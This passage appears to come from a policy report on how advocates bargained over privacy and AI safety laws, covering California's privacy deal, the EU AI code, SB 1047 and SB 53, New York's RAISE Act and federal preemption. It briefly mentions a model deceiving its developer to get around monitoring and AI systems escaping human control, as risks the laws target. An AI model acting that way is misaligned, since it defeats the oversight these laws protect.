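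The measure would have let people find out what personal information companies held about them and stop companies from selling it. Business groups raised more than $2 million to fight it. But as the deadline for removing measures from the ballot approached, they feared they would lose, so they worked with two legislators on a bill Mactaggart could accept, as IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* recounts. Legislators got the amended bill, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, a day before the deadline and passed it 69 to 0 in one chamber and 36 to 0 in the other, Capitol Weekly reported. The governor signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew the measure.

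The statute kept the basic rights and added some, such as a right to have information deleted. Its concessions were mostly about enforcement, as comparisons in Hunton's *California Assembly Bill Aims to Avert State Ballot Initiative Related to Privacy*, ZwillGen's *What's in the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* and JD Supra's *California Legislative Effort to Avert Privacy Ballot Initiative* show. Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)* notes that the statute and the initiative also differed on prices.

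| Provision | Ballot measure | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Over any violation | Only over data breaches |
| Damages in private lawsuits | $1,000, or up to $3,000 for knowing violations | $100 to $750 |
| Public enforcement | Attorney General or district attorneys | Attorney General, for most provisions |
| Time to fix a violation | None | 30 days |
| Charging more to people who refuse the sale of their data | Forbidden | Allowed within limits |

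Industry would not accept a deal that included the private right to sue. Without that right, a company that ignored the law faced enforcement mainly by one public office with many other duties. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, acknowledged that the bill did less than the measure but supported the bill as a significant improvement on existing law. It also promised to campaign for the measure if the deal fell through, which helped to keep the measure a threat until the bill passed.

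### What the threat changed

Usually, if negotiations over a bill fail, nothing passes. With the ballot measure pending, failure would instead lead to a vote that industry might lose. Suppose the measure has a 60% chance of winning, and that if it wins, its sponsors gain 100 points and industry loses 100. Campaigning would set the sponsors back 10 points and industry 20, whether or not the measure wins. The sponsors can then expect to gain 60 − 10 = 50 points from a vote, and industry can expect to lose 60 + 20 = 80. Both sides would therefore do better with a statute that gives the sponsors between 50 and 80 points and takes the same number from industry.

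If the measure's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range rises to 70–100. Without enough signatures, the measure can't reach the ballot, and industry has no reason to accept any statute. These numbers are invented, but they fit what happened. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as a serious threat to the state's economy, but no legislator voted against it. The Senate's leader, Toni Atkins, complained of being stuck "between the biggest rock and the smallest hard space", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018).

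The two sides also structured the deal so that neither had to trust the other. *The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (California Legislature, 2018) was conditional on Mactaggart withdrawing the measure, and he did not have to withdraw it until the governor had signed the act. But the deal did not cover the eighteen months before the law took effect.

Businesses used that time to seek changes to the law. CalChamber, the Chamber's news service, pointed out to members that legislators could amend the statute before 2020, whereas changing the ballot measure would have taken another public vote. Less than six weeks after the deal, in a letter titled *SB 1121 (Dodd)* (2018), a business coalition thanked legislators for getting the measure off the ballot and asked them to revise the new law. Some of those requests may have been fair, since legislators had written the law in a great hurry.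 More bills followed in 2019, and Mactaggart's side thought some would have weakened the law significantly.

The sponsors therefore went back to the ballot. The text of their new measure, *Consumer Privacy*, warned that future legislation could undermine people's rights unless voters acted. Californians approved it in November 2020 as Proposition 24. The measure set up a privacy agency and allowed legislators to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose. SCOCAblog's *How California lives with two legislatures* explains that this condition is common in Californian ballot measures. Proposition 24 protected the 2018 compromise but did not restore the general right to sue, the largest concession the sponsors had made that year.

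This method needs a rich sponsor and a state that allows ballot measures. Campaigners for child safety rules on AI tried it in California in 2026. There are no federal ballot measures, so a group that wants a federal law needs another credible threat, such as a strict state bill that is close to passing.

### Europe's code for AI models

In the European Union, the threat came from an existing law. The AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and requires them to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most powerful ones. A code of practice explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argued that showing compliance another way would take much more effort, and that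 the European Commission would have to propose other rules if large companies didn't sign.

Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the code. They published a first draft in November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024) and collected comments from companies, academics and civil society on each version. More than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed by the final text of July 2025, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

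The list of risks that every signatory must assess changed most between the second and third drafts. The second draft's list included large-scale illegal discrimination. The third kept only four compulsory risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. It moved risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, into an appendix of risks that companies could choose to consider. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from campaign groups published by CDT, which Berman had founded, objected that this abandoned basic protections. The final code kept the same four compulsory risks but also told companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

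The final code kept more of the requirement for outside assessment. The third draft committed signatories to obtaining an independent assessment before releasing a powerful model, unless they could show that the model was safe enough without one. The final code still requires outside evaluation, but exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and developers who searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exemption could become important if there are few evaluators, because developers who can't find one may still release their models.

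In the invented American bill, the safety group's allies might have traded away its main demand. In Europe, assessing the risks that AI safety groups worry about most stayed compulsory, while groups concerned with discrimination and abuse lost ground, possibly because companies already tested for weapons and cyberattack risks, so keeping those requirements added little work.

### Complaints about access

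Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that technology companies had used their privileged access to the drafting to weaken the code. The AI Office did hold a separate workshop for model providers in October 2024, in addition to the four working groups (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper and that the American government had also written to the Commission to object. Corporate Europe Observatory later took a second complaint to the European Ombudsman, about consultancies that the Commission had hired to help with the drafting and that allegedly had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

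In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters had already described the process as a collaboration among hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society, informed by three rounds of feedback. Letting everyone comment does not answer the complaint, because only some people get meetings. But the order of events does not prove the complaint either. The drafters could have shortened the compulsory list because companies lobbied them, or because they thought the Act's definition of systemic risk did not cover everything on it. Industry groups said the final code was still too restrictive.

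Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, so refusing gave the company more freedom over how to comply but did not exempt it.

### Delays to the AI Act

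Four months after the code appeared, the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the technical standards companies needed were not ready and denied that the EU was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. European and American technology companies had lobbied for easier rules.

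The EU adopted the delay on 29 June 2026, about a month before the first of these rules were due to apply. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, a delay of one year (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and had only bought time. For supporters of the rules, the delay is a real loss, since companies can deploy hiring or policing systems for another year or more without meeting them.

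Supporters also won some concessions in the negotiations. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that negotiators restored a duty to register systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules. They also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2026. Campaigners had failed to keep those harms on the code's compulsory list, but a year later they got a binding ban in a law meant mainly to reduce the burden on companies.

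The delay did not apply to the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office can still enforce them from the original date of 2 August 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The code may have helped, because the Commission could hardly cite a lack of guidance when the code was finished and most of the leading companies had signed it. If so, the civil society groups that spent months working on the code helped to protect the rules behind it, even though they found the code too weak.

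### Holding on to the terms

Each of these deals came under pressure in a different way, so no single clause would have protected them all. The FCC reinterpreted a definition, Californian legislators could amend a statute by ordinary vote, and the EU moved a starting date. A safety group negotiating a federal AI law would have to consider all three risks, and a change of date is perhaps the easiest to overlook. If preemption of state laws took effect at once but the audits began two years later, opponents could get everything they wanted and then ask Congress to postpone the audits. A clause that ties preemption to the safety duties should therefore cover postponement as well as repeal.

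Clauses like that still need someone to defend them. Mactaggart could pay for a second ballot campaign when the first deal came under attack. EFF lost its policy staff within three months of CALEA's passage. When the FCC extended the law a decade later, EFF and CDT could only raise objections with the agency and then sue.

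## The record of AI safety bills in US states

AI safety groups have won their frontier AI laws in the states, where governors have had more say over the terms than legislatures. California offers the best comparison of a failed bargain with a successful one, because state senator Scott Wiener took two frontier AI bills to the same governor, Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed the weaker SB 53 in September 2025.

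### What Wiener gave up in SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. An outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

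The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed mostly strengthening amendments, including outside audits from 2028. On 15 August Wiener made a longer set of changes, many of them for industry. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. These were the main concessions:

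- Developers owed "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where the earlier text had asked for "reasonable assurance". Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, so a careful developer could meet it even if a model did something nobody had foreseen.
- The state could fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- An existing agency took over the main tasks of a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.
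- False statements to the authorities no longer counted as perjury.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting someone else's model had no duties under the bill.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish redacted safety plans and audit reports, which previously only the regulator would have received. Auditors had to follow binding rules, and the final text brought the first audits forward to 2026. Wiener said the amendments met industry leaders' core concerns, though not every request, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported a view that the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

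### Who stayed opposed

Most of the companies and politicians who had opposed the bill kept opposing it. On 19 August House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker, but still found substantial problems with the bill's "underlying construct". OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener two days later to oppose the bill, after several months of talks with his office. The next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "ill-informed", according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with objections, ThePrint reported.

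OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI, and the Chamber complained that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. Amendments can soften a legal standard or a fine, but no amendment to a state bill could have resolved an objection to state regulation itself. Wiener's concessions may therefore have had no chance of winning these opponents over.

The concessions had more effect on Anthropic, which had earlier promised support if Wiener amended the bill. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. This lukewarm approval had some value, but much less than the backing Anthropic later gave SB 53.

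The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Votes against the bill in the Senate had risen from one to nine while amendments were making it more acceptable to industry. Opposition might have grown further without the amendments, but they did not end the campaign against the bill. The bargaining models predict this result when a concession still leaves the opponent with something worth fighting.

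### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that California might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing, provided that the rules were based on evidence.

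After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said that work on new standards would follow in 2025. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback but promised to continue.

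If the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons, the concessions addressed the wrong problem. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He did not mention perjury or the Frontier Model Division, and the exemption for cheap adaptations had, if anything, narrowed the bill further. But his real reasons may have been different, since he later signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models.

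### How SB 53 came out of an expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and stressed independent evaluation. Wiener built SB 53 around the report. The three leaders said that the law moved towards the report's "trust but verify" principle (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

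Wiener then made further concessions. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the annual revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer. A state department will instead send the Legislature recommendations each year.

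The committee noted that audits had matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation, so Wiener could not cite the experts to defend removing them. Their removal was a concession to opponents, most of whom still did not support the bill. By the hearing of 11 September, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it again, and BSA, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

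CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued that the bill should regulate models by their risk, regardless of the developer's size. The working group had partly supported this view. It had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. But a bill that followed this advice would have covered more companies, and so would probably have drawn more opponents.

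Anthropic eventually endorsed SB 53 in Anthropic (2025), published three days after the last amendments, and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED that the tests in SB 1047 might have gone out of date quickly, and that SB 53 could go further. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for regulators to have the power to update the rules, though legislators had just removed a similar power from the bill to satisfy other companies.

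Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did. It therefore had little to give up, and its endorsement is fairly weak evidence that the rules were good. But the bill also impressed some former critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised this bill's "measure of legislative restraint", AI News reported.

The list of supporters included more than fifty organisations, among them unions, parents' groups and the University of California, though Encode appears under three versions of its name.

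### Scoring the two Californian bills

The table scores each provision by the method described earlier, from 0 if it is absent to 1 if it contains everything the sponsors wanted. The scores are judgements, and other readers could reasonably change most of them by 0.2. The source for the second bill is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | Score | SB 53 as signed | Score |
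|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Published, and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | 1.0 | Published and binding on the company, but with no minimum standard | 0.7 |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | 1.0 | None, though companies must describe how they use outside assessors | 0.1 |
| Liability | State could sue for damages; no release of models with an unreasonable risk | 0.8 | No new liability for harm | 0 |
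| Ability to shut down | Required before training | 1.0 | Not required | 0 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt | 1.0 | Within 15 days, in most cases only after someone was hurt | 0.5 |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | 1.0 | Employees who work on serious safety risks | 0.5 |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | 0.7 | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm | 0.2 |

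SB 1047 scores 6.5 out of 7 and SB 53 scores 2.0. Without either bill, the score would have been about 0.2, because California already protected employees who report breaches of the law. SB 53 therefore gave its sponsors 4.5 points less than the bill they first sent to Newsom, but about 1.8 more than they would have had with no new law.

Much of that gain came from terms that industry had already accepted. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on safety testing and protocols, which SB 53 turned into law. If safety plans count as the shared goal, the sponsors won 0.7 of the one point available for them, but only 1.1 of the 5.8 points available for everything else. These figures use equal weights, but someone who fears a catastrophe would probably give audits and the release ban more weight than the rest, which would lower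 SB 53's score.

Fines fell the most. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $200 million training a model could have owed up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a second. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. However, a developer that fails to publish its safety plan but harms nobody can be fined under SB 53, and could not have been under SB 1047.

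SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights within three days, even if the thieves had not yet used them. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, when a warning is less useful. Under SB 53, developers must report an incident before anyone is hurt only if, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities.

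SB 53 also contains a few provisions that SB 1047 did not. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only inside the company, where dangerous abilities might appear first. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Members of the public can report incidents. The summaries may be the most valuable of these provisions to a group worried about AI systems escaping control, although the state must keep them confidential.

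### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, on 12 June 2025. The bill's next opponent was Governor Kathy Hochul. Unusually, a New York governor can offer to sign a bill if legislative leaders agree to pass a second one that changes it. Hochul had done this with roughly one bill in seven, more than any predecessor, according to MultiState (2025). No rule compels the legislature to pass the second bill after the governor signs the first, but no legislature has broken such a deal. The governor relies on the legislature's need to make deals in later years. A trade association negotiating over one bill may not have that security.

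Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported in December that the governor's opening offer crossed out the bill's entire text and substituted language almost identical to SB 53. City & State (2025) described an apparent stalemate in which Hochul treated the draft as her best offer and legislators could not accept so much weakening. Legislative leaders then got parts of the draft strengthened, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. She said in her approval message that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). The Senate passed the agreed amendments 58 to 1 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*), and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

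| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Score | Agreed with Hochul | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Published with redactions; safeguards required; officials could see the full text | 1.0 | Published frameworks that follow standard criteria | 0.7 |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | 1.0 | Removed | 0 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 1.0 | 72 hours | 1.0 |
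| Fines | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | 0.8 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | 0.3 |
| State office for frontier AI | None | 0 | New office to receive reports | 0.5 |

*Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the safety plans and fines in the June text, and *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records the removal of the release ban. The California committee described the June bill as protecting employees and contractors who report dangers, but AI Law Wiki lists only employees under the amended law. If both are right, contractors in New York lost the same protection that contractors in California did.

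The loss of the release ban matters most because the ban was the only clause in the table that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Adding up the columns would hide this, since the new office would partly offset the loss. The office was still a gain. In her approval message, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul says the office will also help to "facilitate transparency and safety". Incident reports are more useful when someone is assigned to read them, and staff who see them every week may notice gaps in the law that legislators would miss.

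The deal also changed which companies owe the full duties. The June bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, while the amended law applies to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this change as narrowing the scope. The amended law leaves out a well-funded laboratory that trains very powerful models but has almost no revenue, which the June bill would have covered.

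Compared with SB 53, New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a higher fine for repeat offenders and a dedicated office. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still found that the New York law closely tracks California's in many respects. Romer and Rosenthal's model would predict this, because once Hochul had replaced the legislature's text with SB 53, legislators were bargaining over additions to SB 53 rather than cuts to their own bill.

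Wiener's concessions in California therefore affected the terms in New York. California's sponsors gave up audits and settled for a $1 million fine, and Hochul offered New York the resulting text six months after its legislature had passed a stronger bill. A national movement that bargains state by state should perhaps count this effect on other states among the drawbacks of a concession. But without a Californian law to copy, Hochul might have vetoed RAISE.

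### Utah and Colorado

HB 286, which Republican Doug Fiefia introduced in Utah in 2026, was modest from the beginning. It used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors might use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

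On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader, also a Republican, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. A sponsor can weaken a particular duty that an opponent objects to, but Fiefia had no compromise to offer because the Trump administration wanted states to stay out of the subject, and a milder bill would still have been a state AI law. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things can affect a primary, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not end Fiefia's career in the party.

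Colorado's AI Act came under pressure after the legislature passed it in 2024. The act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it was not a frontier safety law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over it. Before any court had ruled, Colorado rewrote the act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new law relies on giving people notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

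The order of events suggests that the threat of losing in court helped produce the rewrite, though legislators may have wanted it anyway. If the lawsuits mattered, Colorado gave up requirements that a judge might have upheld. In that case, supporters of a state law may need money for a legal defence as much as votes. A notice-based law gives opponents less to sue over, partly because it requires less of them.

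### Rival measures on the Californian ballot

Mactaggart's privacy measure worked as a threat because industry had no popular alternative to offer. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and the media, tried a similar tactic in October 2025. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of AI chatbots, the group filed a ballot measure with similar provisions, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported. OpenAI then proposed its own measure, and the two merged their proposals in January 2026.

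A rival measure weakens a ballot threat even if voters like both. When Californians approve two measures that conflict, the provisions of the one with more votes prevail. Suppose the campaigners' measure has a 60% chance of becoming law on its own, but a company's milder measure would get more votes in half of the cases where the campaigners' measure passes. The campaigners' chance falls to 30%, and they also have to pay to explain to voters how two measures with nearly the same title differ. Merging then looks attractive, even on terms they would have refused a few months earlier.

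Common Sense Media also gained a partner with money for collecting signatures, and OpenAI gained a say in the wording of rules that would bind it. Unlike Mactaggart's deal, the merger did not itself produce a law, because voters or legislators still had to approve what the partners agreed on. The campaigners had given up some of their leverage before getting a law in return.

### Did the concessions make the laws possible?

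California's Senate passed the strong bill, SB 1047, by almost the same vote as the weaker SB 53 a year later. The final vote was 30 to 9 for SB 1047 and 29 to 8 for SB 53, the latter according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second, so if the concessions made the difference, they did so with him rather than with legislators.

Newsom probably would not have signed SB 53 without some of the concessions. The bill has no release ban, no duty of reasonable care and no damages for harm. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, and it is hard to imagine him accepting those clauses in SB 53 without a new disaster to justify them. Hochul also insisted on removing a release ban from New York's bill. Both governors, Democrats in states with large technology or financial industries, accepted disclosure requirements but rejected rules about which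 models a company may release.

The case for the concessions of September 2025 is weaker. Newsom's experts had favored independent evaluation, and the audits would not have begun until 2030, after he had left office. Wiener removed the audits for the associations' benefit, but most of the associations stayed opposed. Newsom might have signed SB 53 with the audits in it, or he might have told Wiener privately that they had to be removed. Outsiders cannot tell which unless Newsom or Wiener describes those conversations, and the sponsors may have given up their most important remaining clause without gaining anything.

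The New York case shows more clearly what holding out can achieve, because both Governor Hochul's opening text and the final text are known. Legislators refused what she presented as her best offer and got a better one within days. Her firmness was at least partly a bargaining position, as one would expect from Wolton's model. The legislators took a risk, since she could have vetoed the bill and left them with nothing until the next session.

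Another explanation is that SB 1047 itself made SB 53 possible. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI threats. Because he had vetoed it while agreeing that the danger was real, he needed an alternative, so he appointed the working group whose report became SB 53. If Wiener had started in 2024 with a bill about published safety plans, there might have been no veto, no report and perhaps little public interest. On this account, the strong bill was useful because its sponsors had not compromised enough to save it. A radical demand can similarly help moderates by changing what the other side expects, though here the same people made both demands.

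Congress's failure to act also strengthened the case for a state law. In 2024, Governor Newsom was still pointing to guidance that federal agencies were preparing, but his office later said that SB 53 was particularly important because the federal government had not passed sensible AI policy. AI had also become more capable and more widely discussed by then, which would have helped any AI safety bill.

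These explanations may all be partly true, and two signed laws and one veto are too few cases to separate them statistically. The most plausible combination is that SB 1047 and its veto put the subject on Newsom's agenda, and that dropping liability and the release ban then made a law acceptable to governors. The outcome also depends heavily on who has the power to decide. In Utah, Fiefia's bill had roughly the same requirements as the law Newsom had signed, but it died because the president's staff objected to it.

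### First step or substitute

Supporters of SB 53 mostly present it as a beginning. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters see it as a critical first step and that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. Anthropic called it a strong foundation to build on. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047, was less enthusiastic, and its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to that bill. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of both bills, announced in its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) that the signing concluded a multi-year campaign. A press release may not reflect the group's strategy, but a group that sees a disclosure law as the end of a campaign may have trouble raising money for the next one.

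Critics of SB 53 can point to how others have used it. City & State wrote that the law passed only after significant changes requested by powerful AI developers, and Hochul then used it to replace a stronger bill. Transformer reported that the Software & Information Industry Association responded to SB 53 by asking Congress for a single national framework, so at least one trade group saw the law as a reason to take AI regulation away from the states. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the weakening of RAISE to a conflict between pressure from technology companies and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

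Some evidence also supports the optimists. Anthropic backed a law that did not require audits in 2025, and by 2026 it was proposing audits and a power to block releases. Disclosure can make such rules easier to write, because legislators will know what companies test for and which incidents they report. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, although the Legislature can ignore them. None of this has yet restored a clause that either governor removed or refused.

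So far there is little official evidence about whether companies comply. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and California's first yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from January 2027, the month RAISE takes effect. Even then, California will publish only anonymous totals. The incident reports, summaries on internal use and employee complaints are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them.

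Outsiders can check whether each large developer has published a safety framework and a report with each new model, but they can't easily check whether the company follows its framework, which is the duty that gives the plans legal force. An auditor could have checked that. Without one, the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the fines, will depend on company disclosures and on employees willing to come forward. SB 53 does not protect an outside tester who reports a problem found while working under contract.

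## Bargaining in Congress over federal limits on state AI laws

Congress could cancel the state frontier safety laws with a single act, and Republican leaders and the White House have been trying to pass one since the summer of 2025. At first they offered almost nothing in return. By July 2026 a prominent House Republican was sponsoring a bill with mandatory audits and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Congress had passed none of these proposals by 4 December 2026. The record therefore consists only of offers and refusals, and nobody knows how any of the deals would have worked.

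### The moratorium of 2025

The first proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Republicans put the moratorium in the budget reconciliation bill, where every provision has to affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to federal broadband grants.

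This gave opponents a new argument. Advocacy groups warned that a state that regulated AI would risk its share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, even though the bill set aside only $500 million for AI (Axios, 2025). Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who opposed the moratorium.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic in the Senate, negotiated a compromise with Cruz on 29 June. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But to keep such a law, a state would have had to prove that the law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Axios (2025). A court could therefore have struck down a child safety law requiring chatbot companies to check users' ages if it found the checks too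 expensive, even though the law belonged to an exempt category.

Advocacy groups said Tennessee would lose its own protections for children and artists because of this loophole. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Democrats in moving to delete the moratorium, and the Senate deleted it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The opposition was less solid than the Senate vote suggests. Andrews reported that the amended moratorium had momentum until Blackburn backed out. Once it had collapsed, senators had little reason to vote for a provision that was about to lose. Neither version contained any safety rules, so the groups gave none up by fighting it.

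Republicans tried again that November, this time hoping to use the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They dropped the measure in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it controversial (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband money. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the state with the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI rules than any other. The order cannot repeal state laws, but lawsuits and lost grants make them more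 expensive to keep, which weakens the safety groups' fallback without giving them anything in return.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but accepted that states should keep their powers to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud.

### What the June draft offered

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first offer with serious safety rules, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced in April that it had built Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

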